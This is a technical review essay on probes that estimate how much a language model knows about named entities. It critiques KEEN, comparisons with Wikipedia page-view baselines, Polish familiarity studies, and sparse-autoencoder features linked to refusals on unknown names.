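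*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to predict whether an answer will be correct. But the probes use the hidden state at the last token of the whole question, which includes information about the relation as well as the entity, and they predict the correctness of one answer at a time.

A rerun would probably need harder questions. If a newer model answers most of the existing ones correctly, accuracy will vary less between entities, and the correlation could fall even if the hidden states are just as informative.

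### The vocabulary version

The basic probe's weights are hard to interpret because the numbers in a hidden state have no obvious meaning. Gottesman and Geva therefore trained another version on vocabulary scores. They converted the hidden state from each of the three layers into one score per token in the model's vocabulary, then rescaled and averaged the scores as before. This probe has one weight per token, or about 32,000 weights for Llama 2 and 50,000 for Pythia.

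This version performs almost exactly like the basic one, as the mathematics would lead one to expect. If W is the matrix that converts a normalised hidden state h into vocabulary scores, then

θ · (Wh) = (Wᵀθ) · h.

If we ignore the rescaling, any weighted sum of the scores is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised hidden state. The conversion links each weight to a word or word fragment but adds no information.

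To get a shorter list, Gottesman and Geva pick the tokens with the most influential weights and train a new probe on those alone. With 50 tokens, the correlation with per-entity accuracy falls by 0.04 to 0.07 for GPT2-XL and the Pythia models, and by 0.10 or 0.11 for the Llama 2 models and Vicuna. Gottesman and Geva don't consider the decline substantial, but for Llama 2 7B the new probe explains 28% of the variation between entities, down from 41%. The 50-token probe also does worse than the attention probe on four of the six models.

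A positive weight means a high score for the token raises the estimate. In Pythia 12B, the influential tokens with positive weights include "Senator", "Players", "Statistical" and "nationality", and in Vicuna 13B they include "athlet", "Movie" and "GitHub". Those with negative weights are mostly fragments, abbreviations and numbers, such as "lys", "imi", "16" and "istol", but they also include "circadian", "hurt" and "book".

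Gottesman and Geva compared how these tokens rank in the vocabulary scores for entities at the two extremes of accuracy. The negative tokens generally ranked above the positive ones for entities with an accuracy of 0, and below them for entities with an accuracy of 1. With 50 tokens in Pythia 12B, the negative tokens ranked higher on average in both groups, but the groups still differed clearly. They suggest that positive tokens mark clusters of knowledge, while negative tokens mark "holes", where the hidden state contains less information and so promotes less meaningful tokens.

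The paper's examples of clusters are entities with high scores for a particular token. "Senator" scores highly for Rand Paul and Chelsea Clinton, and "Movie" for *Iron Man 3* and *Friday the 13th Part 2*. All the listed entities have accuracies 0.15 to 0.55 above the model's average. These are selected examples, however, and the tokens follow topics more than types of entity. For instance, "Players" also scores highly for *Moneyball*, a film about baseball.

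Entity type may explain some of this more simply. If the questions about films are easier, "Movie" could get a positive weight even if the model knew no more about films than about anything else. Fragments might also score highly because rare names split into unusual pieces, and the hidden state at the last piece still reflects its spelling.

Individual weights also need careful interpretation. There are tens of thousands of tokens but only 2,223 training entities, so many different sets of weights would fit about equally well, and another training run might favour different words. A high score for "Senator" shows only that the model associates the name with senators. That association may be wrong, as with the actor whose hidden state held associations that belonged to a rabbi.

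### Why the estimates cluster in the middle

KEEN's estimates are too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. Gottesman and Geva fitted a straight line to the estimates from each probe. For the hidden-state probes, the lines are

Pythia 12B: estimate = 0.436 × accuracy + 0.282

Vicuna 13B: estimate = 0.359 × accuracy + 0.317

The probe's estimates therefore average 0.32 for entities about which Vicuna gets everything wrong and 0.68 for those about which it gets everything right, so they span only about a third of the range from 0 to 1. The biography probes also compress the range, with slopes of 0.51 for Pythia and 0.43 for Vicuna.

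Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex probe may be needed to capture all the variation. That might help, but the shrinkage doesn't by itself show that the probe is too simple. Any method trained to minimise squared error will stay close to the average when it is unsure, because squared error penalises large misses heavily. For an ideal predictor of this kind, the slope of the line equals the squared correlation, r². Vicuna's correlation of 0.60 gives 0.36, almost exactly the observed slope, and Pythia's 0.64 gives 0.41, close to the observed 0.436. Noise in the labels also contributes. Some entities have a measured accuracy of 0 only because the model happened to miss all five questions about them, so an estimate above 0 is right for them.

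The slope for predicting accuracy from the estimate, rather than the reverse, is r² divided by the slope above, which gives about 1.0 for Vicuna and 0.94 for Pythia. So if one entity's estimate is 0.1 higher than another's, its accuracy will be about 0.1 higher on average. The probe tends to underestimate well-known entities because it fails to give many of them a high estimate, but the high estimates it does give aren't systematically too low.

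The estimates can still be too high or too low overall. Pythia's average accuracy is about 0.35. At that accuracy, the line for the hidden-state probe gives an estimate of 0.43, while the line for the attention probe gives 0.33. This is how the hidden-state probe can order entities better and still have the larger squared error. The offset may result from choosing checkpoints by correlation, and subtracting a constant from the estimates would remove most of it.

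### What happens when the model learns something new

If the probe measures knowledge, its estimate should rise when the model learns more about an entity. Gottesman and Geva tested this with 20 entities from the test set. For each one, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. They applied the original probe without retraining it. On average, the model's accuracy rose by 0.16 and the probe's estimate by 0.18.

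The close match is encouraging, but similar averages don't show that the estimate rose most for the entities where accuracy rose most. More importantly, fine-tuning on text about someone for 100 passes teaches the model facts but also makes the name more familiar, and familiarity alone could have raised the estimate. Fine-tuning on text that repeats the name but answers none of the questions would test this.

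Each time, they also checked 256 entities that the new text was not about. The model's accuracy on these fell, as is common after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, but the probe's estimates stayed about the same. Either the probe failed to detect a real loss of knowledge, or the information was still in the hidden states and the model had stopped using it.

To find out, they turned to the 85 entities mentioned earlier, whose average accuracy had roughly halved, in this case after fine-tuning on the Wikipedia page of Adil Shamoo. They had picked these entities because their estimates had not fallen; the average had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They then copied hidden states from one point in the computation to another, a technique called activation patching, in two experiments:

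- **Within the fine-tuned model.** They copied the hidden states of the name's tokens from one of layers 20 to 23 into layer 30, the second-to-last. This is the experiment already described, which restored accuracy almost completely.
- **Into the original model.** They copied the hidden states of all tokens in the question from the same layers of the fine-tuned model into layer 30 of the model as it was before fine-tuning. Accuracy returned to within about 0.03 of its original level.

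The table shows five of the 18 entities for which they published individual results.

| Entity | Estimate before / after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Patched within fine-tuned model | Patched into original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Deep* | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *Reds* | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Charles V | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
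| "A Whole New World" | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Radek Opršal | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Gottesman and Geva conclude that the later layers of the fine-tuned model suppress information that the hidden states still contain. Their experiments support this, but patching probably recovers less accuracy than they report. They counted a question as correct if patching from any of four layers produced the right answer, so each question had four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one was right would be 34%. In 8 of the 18 published cases, at least one kind of patching gave higher accuracy than the model had before fine-tuning, which the extra attempts might explain. Applying the four-attempt rule to the model before fine-tuning would give a fairer baseline.

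The second experiment is also less specific to names than the first. It copies the hidden state at the end of the question too, and by layers 20 to 23 the model may already have moved the answer there.

*Inside-Out* (Ben David, Ofek and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies hinted that models hold more facts than they express, but didn't clearly define or demonstrate this. It proposes measuring a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. This measures external knowledge when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when they come from its internal computation. Applying this measure to the 85 entities would test the suppression account without giving the model several attempts at each answer.

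After fine-tuning, the KEEN probe's average estimate for these entities was twice the model's actual accuracy. Whatever the cause of the gap, a probe trained on one version of a model needs fresh labels before users can rely on it for the next version.

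## Testing the estimate against popularity

Wikipedia page views are free and don't require access to a model's hidden states. They also predict accuracy to some extent, because models tend to know more about the subjects that people write and read about most. A probe is only worth training if it predicts accuracy better than page views alone, either by itself or combined with them.

### Why models know more about popular entities

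*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA and found that, for almost every relation, they answered more accurately about entities with more page views. The correlation between log monthly views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. Averaging over several questions reduces noise, which raises the correlation. With the mean accuracy of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier, a correlation of 0.2 with single answers becomes 0.35 with accuracy on five questions.

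Larger models gained mostly on popular entities. The GPT-3 model answered 35% of all questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%, but on the 4,000 least popular questions they scored 19% and 16%. The effect of popularity also varies by model. In *Beyond Questions*, coverage rose with popularity for GPT-5.4 but stayed at about 9% for Llama 4 Scout.

Page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measures this more directly by counting the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of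 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

People with the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested for causation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a dataset of web text, then trained another after removing every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few.

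Counting only the documents that mention the entity worked less well. Among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the entity's own count no longer correlated with accuracy. A model may be trained on thousands of documents about Dante without learning a detail that only two of them mention. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) similarly found that as entities became more prominent, models got much better at naming them but only slightly better at dating their founding. Page views and the knowledge estimate both give one number per entity, so neither can reflect such differences between facts about the same entity.

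*LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets during training, and suggests that when a fact first appears may also matter. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often an entity appears from how often a particular form of its name appears, a distinction that page views don't capture.

Frequency still matters when developers train a finished model further. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), an entity's frequency in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about it, and some rare entities' facts were never learned by any model.

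### Page views and exposure in training

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured how well an entity's page views reflect its mentions in training data. They used OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data, and counted entity mentions in all 7.4 trillion tokens. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most.

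Across the 400 entities of each type, the Spearman correlation between mentions and page views averaged 0.76. It was only 0.10 among the rare entities and 0.41 among the common ones.

The overall correlation is less impressive than it looks, because page views would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.75 if they sorted entities perfectly into rare and common but ranked them at random within each group. The correlation for rare entities may be misleadingly low, because correlations shrink when the values cover a narrow range. Testing the 4,600 entities of each type that Mozafari and colleagues left out would better show how well page views rank ordinary names. For a different set of entities, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of only 0.34 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

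For rare entities, models' judgments of popularity tracked mentions better than page views did. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B which of two entities was more popular, repeated this for every pair within a group, and ranked the entities by the answers. This ranking correlated with mentions at about 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rare entities, where the correlation for page views was a third as large.

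Exposure also affects how a model represents facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues had used to extract facts from a name's hidden state. They scored each relation's map by how often editing the hidden state with it made the model give another entity's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. In the OLMo models, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the entities and their answers appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for how often the entities appeared at all. Scores were nearly perfect once a relation's entity-answer pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B.

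Merullo and colleagues then tried to infer from a model how often answers appeared in its training data. They trained a predictor on OLMo, using the quality of the linear maps and the model's output probabilities and accuracy, and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of answers, compared with 42% for a predictor without the map features and 31% for guessing the average.

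However, individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the one about Prince Harry's. It also did much less well, relative to guessing the average, at estimating how often an entity and its answer appeared together.

A hidden state may reveal how often a name appeared in a model's training data more readily than how often a particular fact did. This complicates any comparison between a probe and page views, because the probe could outperform them just by measuring the name's frequency more accurately, without detecting anything else about what the model knows.

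### KEEN against page views

Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with the total number of views of each entity's Wikipedia page. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with per-entity accuracy, and the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for.

| Model | Correlation, page views | Correlation, KEEN | Variation, page views | Variation, KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 9% | 36% |
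| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.68 | 10% | 46% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 8% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.64 | 7% | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.58 | 6% | 34% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 7% | 36% |

Gottesman and Geva conclude that popularity describes general trends but often fails for individual entities. Raw page views are a weak baseline for a Pearson correlation, because a few famous pages get far more views than the rest, so the gap between the estimate and popularity is less decisive than it looks. Suppose five entities have 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 views, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The order by views matches the order by accuracy exactly, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of views is 1. With raw views the correlation is only 0.76, because the most popular entity lies so far from the others.

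With many entities the loss can be much larger. If views follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the correlation between views and their own logarithm is

s / √(e^(s²) − 1),

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of views. When one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of five in views, the result is 0.46, and for a factor of ten it is 0.16. If accuracy depended on the logarithm of views and the factor were five, Vicuna's raw correlation of 0.26 would correspond to about 0.57 on a log scale, close to KEEN's 0.60. Gottesman and Geva don't report the spread of page views, so the real figure could be quite different.

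They did try a log scale with a threshold, and describe the result in a footnote. KEEN still did better for every model on both tasks, except for a near-tie on Vicuna's biographies. There, the popularity baseline's correlation with the share of correct claims rose from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. With only about 40 people in the test, a difference of 0.01 is meaningless. KEEN's lead over page views on the question task is probably smaller than the table suggests too, but the footnote gives no other correlations on the log scale, so it's unclear by how much.

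Page views may also work better for biographies because the subjects are all people. In the question task, 10,000 views may not indicate the same level of knowledge for a film as for a footballer. KEEN may be able to adjust for the type of entity, which a page-view count can't do.

### Recognising a name and getting the facts right

Brzezinka's two studies from July 2026 test popularity by comparing hidden states for famous, obscure and fabricated names. The first used the Polish Bielik models and the sets of 42 names described earlier. Each model read a Polish question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence", and Brzezinka took measurements at the question's last token. Within a category, only the name changes, so any difference in the measurements must come from the name.

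Two of the measures need no training. They describe whether activity inside an MLP is concentrated in a few of its neurons or spread over many. If the neurons have activations a₁, a₂ and so on, each neuron's share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and the two measures of dispersion are

inverse participation ratio = Σ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If four neurons have activations (3, 1, 0, 0), the squares are 9, 1, 0 and 0, so the shares are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The inverse participation ratio is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If the activations were (1, 1, 1, 1), every share would be 0.25, the ratio would be 0.25 and the entropy would be 1.39. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Brzezinka proposed that recalling a familiar entity would involve concentrated activity,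 with a high ratio and low entropy, while an unfamiliar name would produce more diffuse activity.

In every category and model size, the better of the two measures separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Brzezinka chose the best layer for each result, which would inflate the scores even if there were no signal. To check this for athletes, Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection thousands of times. The best dispersion score exceeded about 0.70 in 5% of shuffles, so selection can't explain the results.

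Fabricated names could still stand out just because they are unusual strings. The number of tokens in a name separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the model's tokenizer. But dispersion also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. It separated obscure athletes from fabricated ones at 0.70 to 0.82, even though the models should know almost nothing about either. So part of the signal may come from how names look, or from slight familiarity with some of the obscure athletes.

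Probes also worked on categories they weren't trained on, with average scores of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The worst results involved cities, where the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same neutral wording for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities.

As the models got larger, their answers about the same famous athletes improved much more than the recognition scores did. Brzezinka collected five answers per athlete and marked them strictly or leniently, as described earlier.

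| Bielik model | AUROC, dispersion | AUROC, probe | All 5 correct, strict | All 5 correct, lenient | At least 3 correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

Brzezinka concludes that recognising an entity is different from being reliable about it. The smallest model's results support this well. It distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but didn't describe any of the famous ones correctly five times in a row. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but added an invented title.

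The two trends differ partly because of the measures used, though. Famous and fabricated entities are so easy to tell apart that even the smallest model's AUROC is close to 1. Requiring five correct answers out of five, however, is so strict that a model with an independent 80% chance of answering correctly each time would pass for only 33% of athletes. With lenient marking and only three correct answers required, the 4.5B model already passes for 36 of the 42.

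Brzezinka also tested whether the measurements could separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The results were inconsistent. The probe scored 0.93 for the 11B model, with 9 athletes in one group and 33 in the other. For the 1.5B model, with groups of 23 and 19, it scored 0.58, below its 0.68 with shuffled labels. A measure that recognises names almost perfectly may therefore be of little use for predicting which familiar people the model will describe correctly.

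The signal seems to depend on what a particular model was trained on, not just on fame. In Google's Gemma-4 models, dispersion separated famous from fabricated cities and writers with scores of 0.92 to 1.00, but athletes and musicians with scores of only 0.66 to 0.87. The athletes and musicians are mostly famous within Poland, and the larger Gemma-4 model gave five correct answers for only 7 of the 42 athletes.

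### Ten bands of popularity

A test that uses only famous and obscure names can't show whether a score tracks popularity between those extremes. In a pilot with the real names from the Bielik study, familiarity scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with log page views. Perfectly separating two equal groups would give the same correlation, although Brzezinka reports that a correlation also remained among the famous names alone.

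In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) therefore built a larger dataset of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, plus 240 fabricated names. The real entities in each category are divided into ten equal bands by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. The fabricated names have about as many tokens as the real ones, so length is almost useless for telling them apart.

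Twelve models read a question about each name. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands from the fabricated names. The familiarity score is the probe's estimated probability that a name is real. The table shows the Spearman correlation between this score and log page views among the real entities, averaged over the four categories. It also shows the same correlation for dispersion.

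| Model | Correlation, probe | Correlation, dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| PLLuM 4B | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.13 |

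Bielik is a family of models developed for Polish, and the PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models without a particular focus on Polish. The probe's score correlated with popularity in all seven Polish-adapted models and hardly at all in the other five. Size didn't make up for the lack of focus on Polish, as Qwen3 14B scored well below Bielik 1.5B on this test.

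The best evidence that training on Polish text matters comes from the two PLLuM models whose predecessors Brzezinka also tested. The correlation rose from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 for the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 for Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 for its PLLuM version. Each pair had the same architecture, tokenizer and size, but the PLLuM models also went through their own instruction tuning, which may account for part of the change. Brzezinka acknowledges that the twelve models are closer to four independent cases, because models within a family share much of their training.

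The probe's training builds in some link to popularity because it teaches the probe to give high scores to names from the top three bands. A probe that separated those bands perfectly from the other seven but ranked names at random within each group would have a correlation of 0.63, higher than any in the table. In Bielik 11B, however, the score rises through the whole range of popularity, which such a split wouldn't produce. The same training gave correlations near zero in Qwen3, so it can't explain the difference between the families.

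Accuracy followed a similar pattern to the scores. Under strict marking, 6% of Bielik 11B's answers were correct in the least popular band, rising to 68% in the most popular. PLLuM 12B reached 43% in the top band and Qwen3 14B only 16%. Gemma-4 12B rose from 0% to 25%, not counting refusals. The multilingual models knew little about most of these people and places, so there was less knowledge for a score to measure. Polish page views may also be the wrong measure of exposure for models trained mainly on other languages.

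A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 14B still separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.86, and probes on the largest models in the other three families scored between 0.87 and 0.93. Spelling probably explains much of this, since a simple classifier given only short sequences of letters from each name reached 0.786. Brzezinka treats that score as the most spelling could contribute and credits the rest to familiarity. But a language model has seen far more names than the classifier was trained on. Its hidden states may encode that a surname is implausible, or that a first name and surname rarely go together, even if the model has learned nothing about the person. The probes' lead of 0.07 to 0.15 over the classifier therefore can't all be credited to familiarity.

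Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity predicts errors once popularity is known. Adding the familiarity score to a model that already contained log page views and the category improved its predictions of wrong answers for both Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001). This is the most relevant test in the two studies, but the p-values don't show how much the predictions improved. Qwen3 answered mostly correctly for only 7 of the 240 real entities, too few for a reliable result with several predictors. Elsewhere in the paper, Brzezinka describes whether familiarity predicts errors beyond popularity as an open question.

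### What a fair baseline needs

A fair comparison would use log page views from Wikipedia in the languages that make up most of the model's training data, with results published for every model. For English-centred tests, page views are probably a better measure than the number of language editions with an article, although the two gave similar results in Brzezinka's Polish data. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, log English page views correlated at 0.77 with how well models recognised 78 entities, and the number of editions added nothing once page views were included.

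The baseline should also account for topic, because *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models do better in some fields, and worse in others, than an entity's prominence would suggest. The baseline suggested earlier uses the entity's type and the relations in its question set, so adding log page views would cover both topic and popularity. Researchers should fit this combined baseline on the same training entities as the probe.

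Even then, comparing two correlations doesn't show whether the probe adds anything. Let r_p be the correlation between the probe's estimate and accuracy, r_v the correlation between log page views and accuracy, and r_pv the correlation between the estimate and log page views. In a linear model that already contains log page views, adding the probe increases the share of variation explained by

(r_p − r_v · r_pv)² / (1 − r_pv²).

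For Vicuna's biographies, accuracy has a correlation of 0.66 with the KEEN probe's scores and 0.65 with page views. Page views alone explain 42% of the variance in accuracy. Adding the probe would raise that to only 44% if the two predictors had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, but to 57% if it were 0.5. Gottesman and Geva don't report this correlation, and the near-tie between the predictors is compatible with either value. The gain should also be measured on entities that neither predictor was trained on. Popularity leaves many errors to explain, since 48% of Llama 3 8B's answers about the most-viewed subjects were false in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

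A probe could predict accuracy better than page views do and still detect only how often an entity appeared in training, because page views measure that imperfectly. Testing for this requires counts from the training data itself. Mozafari and colleagues have already counted the mentions of 2,000 entities in OLMo 3's training data. Researchers could ask the model questions about those entities, train a probe on some of them, and check on the rest whether its estimates still predict accuracy among entities mentioned equally often.

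## Comparing the estimate with the model's hedging and refusals

We can compare the probe's knowledge estimates with the model's own answers as well as with page views, which are an external proxy for its knowledge. Many models sometimes hedge, meaning that they qualify an answer or respond with "I don't know". A refusal is a hedge that gives no answer. If a model hedges mainly on entities with low knowledge estimates, its behaviour and the probe both indicate that it knows little about those entities.

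Agreement between the estimate and the model's hedging and refusals would support the estimate, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the same information as the probe when it hedges. A rare name could lower the estimate and make a refusal more likely through separate parts of the network. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the refusals change.

A mismatch between the estimate and the model's hedging or refusals wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. The model may answer confidently even when its hidden states indicate that a name is unfamiliar, or refuse to answer about someone it knows well. It may also decide whether to answer by the type of subject, such as declining questions about people but answering questions about places, regardless of how much it knows.

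### KEEN's estimates and hedged questions

Gottesman and Geva calculated the share of questions about each entity on which Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B hedged, and compared it with the estimate from the vocabulary version of KEEN. In both models, the estimate was lower for entities with a higher share of hedged answers. They plot this relationship but don't give a correlation coefficient, so its strength is harder to judge than its direction.

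They detected hedges by searching the answers for twelve exact phrases, which they chose after reading the models' responses. The list includes "I don't know", "I'm not sure", "nobody knows" and "can anyone help me". Searches for set phrases are unreliable because they ignore context. "Nobody knows where he was born" would count as a hedge, although it is a claim about the world, not about what the model knows. The phrases probably also mean different things in the two models. Vicuna is a chat model, but Pythia 12B was not trained as an assistant and only continues text. When it produces "can anyone help me", it may be imitating a forum post.

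Part of the trend also follows from the way Gottesman and Geva mark answers. "I don't know" doesn't contain the name of the right answer, so it normally counts as wrong. If h is the share of questions on which the model hedges and a is its accuracy on the rest, then, ignoring the several variants of each question,

per-entity accuracy = (1 − h) · a.

Suppose that, for every entity, a model correctly answers half of the questions it attempts. Its accuracy would be 0.5 for an entity on which it never hedges and 0.2 for one on which it hedges 60% of the time. Any good predictor of accuracy would therefore give lower estimates to entities with more hedging. Comparing entities with the same accuracy but different amounts of hedging would remove this effect.

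Gottesman and Geva suggest that models may hedge based on features in the entity's representation, much as KEEN bases its estimate on such features. That's plausible, but they didn't alter those features to see whether the hedging changed.

### Low scores before "I don't know"

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a probe that reads the whole question and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Some of the models tested replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer in a fixed format. These replies had lower probe scores than wrong answers did. For instance, one of Mistral 7B's lowest scores was for the birth year of Victoria, a German royal, which it said it didn't know. Its highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

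This comparison avoids one weakness of the KEEN result. "I don't know" and a wrong answer are both marked incorrect, so the marking can't cause the difference between their scores.

The training of the probe might, however. It works by averaging the hidden states before correct answers, averaging those before incorrect answers, and taking the difference. Let q be the share of incorrect answers that are "I don't know". The direction the probe uses is then

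w = μ(correct) − (1 − q) · μ(wrong attempt) − q · μ("I don't know"),

where each μ is an average hidden state. The last term points the probe away from "I don't know" replies, so some of their low scores could be a product of the training data. If q is small, the effect is probably small too. Retraining the probe without these replies would settle the matter.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but their evidence is a set of plots for selected models and datasets, in a part of the paper they call qualitative. They interpret the direction as a measure of confidence and think the model admits ignorance only when its confidence is very low. The plots fit that interpretation, but they would look much the same if obscure questions caused both the low scores and the admissions of ignorance.

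### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues went further by finding signals of familiarity and then changing them. The sparse autoencoders they used, mentioned earlier, rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of many possible directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d and its strength a make up one of the components described earlier, usually called a feature, and b is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in the hidden state, but a feature's strength is zero unless it passes a threshold. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately with as few active features as possible, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

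To find the relevant features, Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and sorted them into known and unknown by the rule described earlier. They then checked which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known entities is

s(known) = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

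and the score for unknown entities is the reverse. A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.7.

They wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature with scores of 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs would rank below one with 0.5 for all four. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

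A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown feature was active more often, as it should be, but it missed nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. Some titles may match older songs or other phrases in the training data, but a single feature still seems to be a fairly crude detector.

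The features might also respond to how predictable a name's tokens are, since the end of a famous name is easy to guess from its beginning. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this in ordinary web text. The correlation between a feature's activation and the probability that the model had given the token was never above 0.07, which they call negligible. But these features are active so rarely that even a clear preference for predictable tokens would produce a low correlation. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens and has a correlation of 0.067. If it were simply on or off, the tokens that activate it would be more predictable than the rest by

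0.067 / √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.87 standard deviations.

That is a large difference. The correlation for the same model's unknown feature is almost exactly zero, so predictability doesn't seem to explain that feature. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

### Strengthening the features

To strengthen a feature, a researcher adds its direction to the hidden state:

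x(new) = x + α · d.

This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They chose α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

For each type of entity, researchers asked the model 100 questions about entities it didn't know. The original model refused some of them, and strengthening the unknown feature made it refuse almost all of them. Strengthening the known feature reduced refusals slightly. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. This last result is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because removing a direction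 doesn't push the hidden state as far outside its usual range as strengthening a feature can.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it learned to act as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training used a recognition mechanism that already existed.

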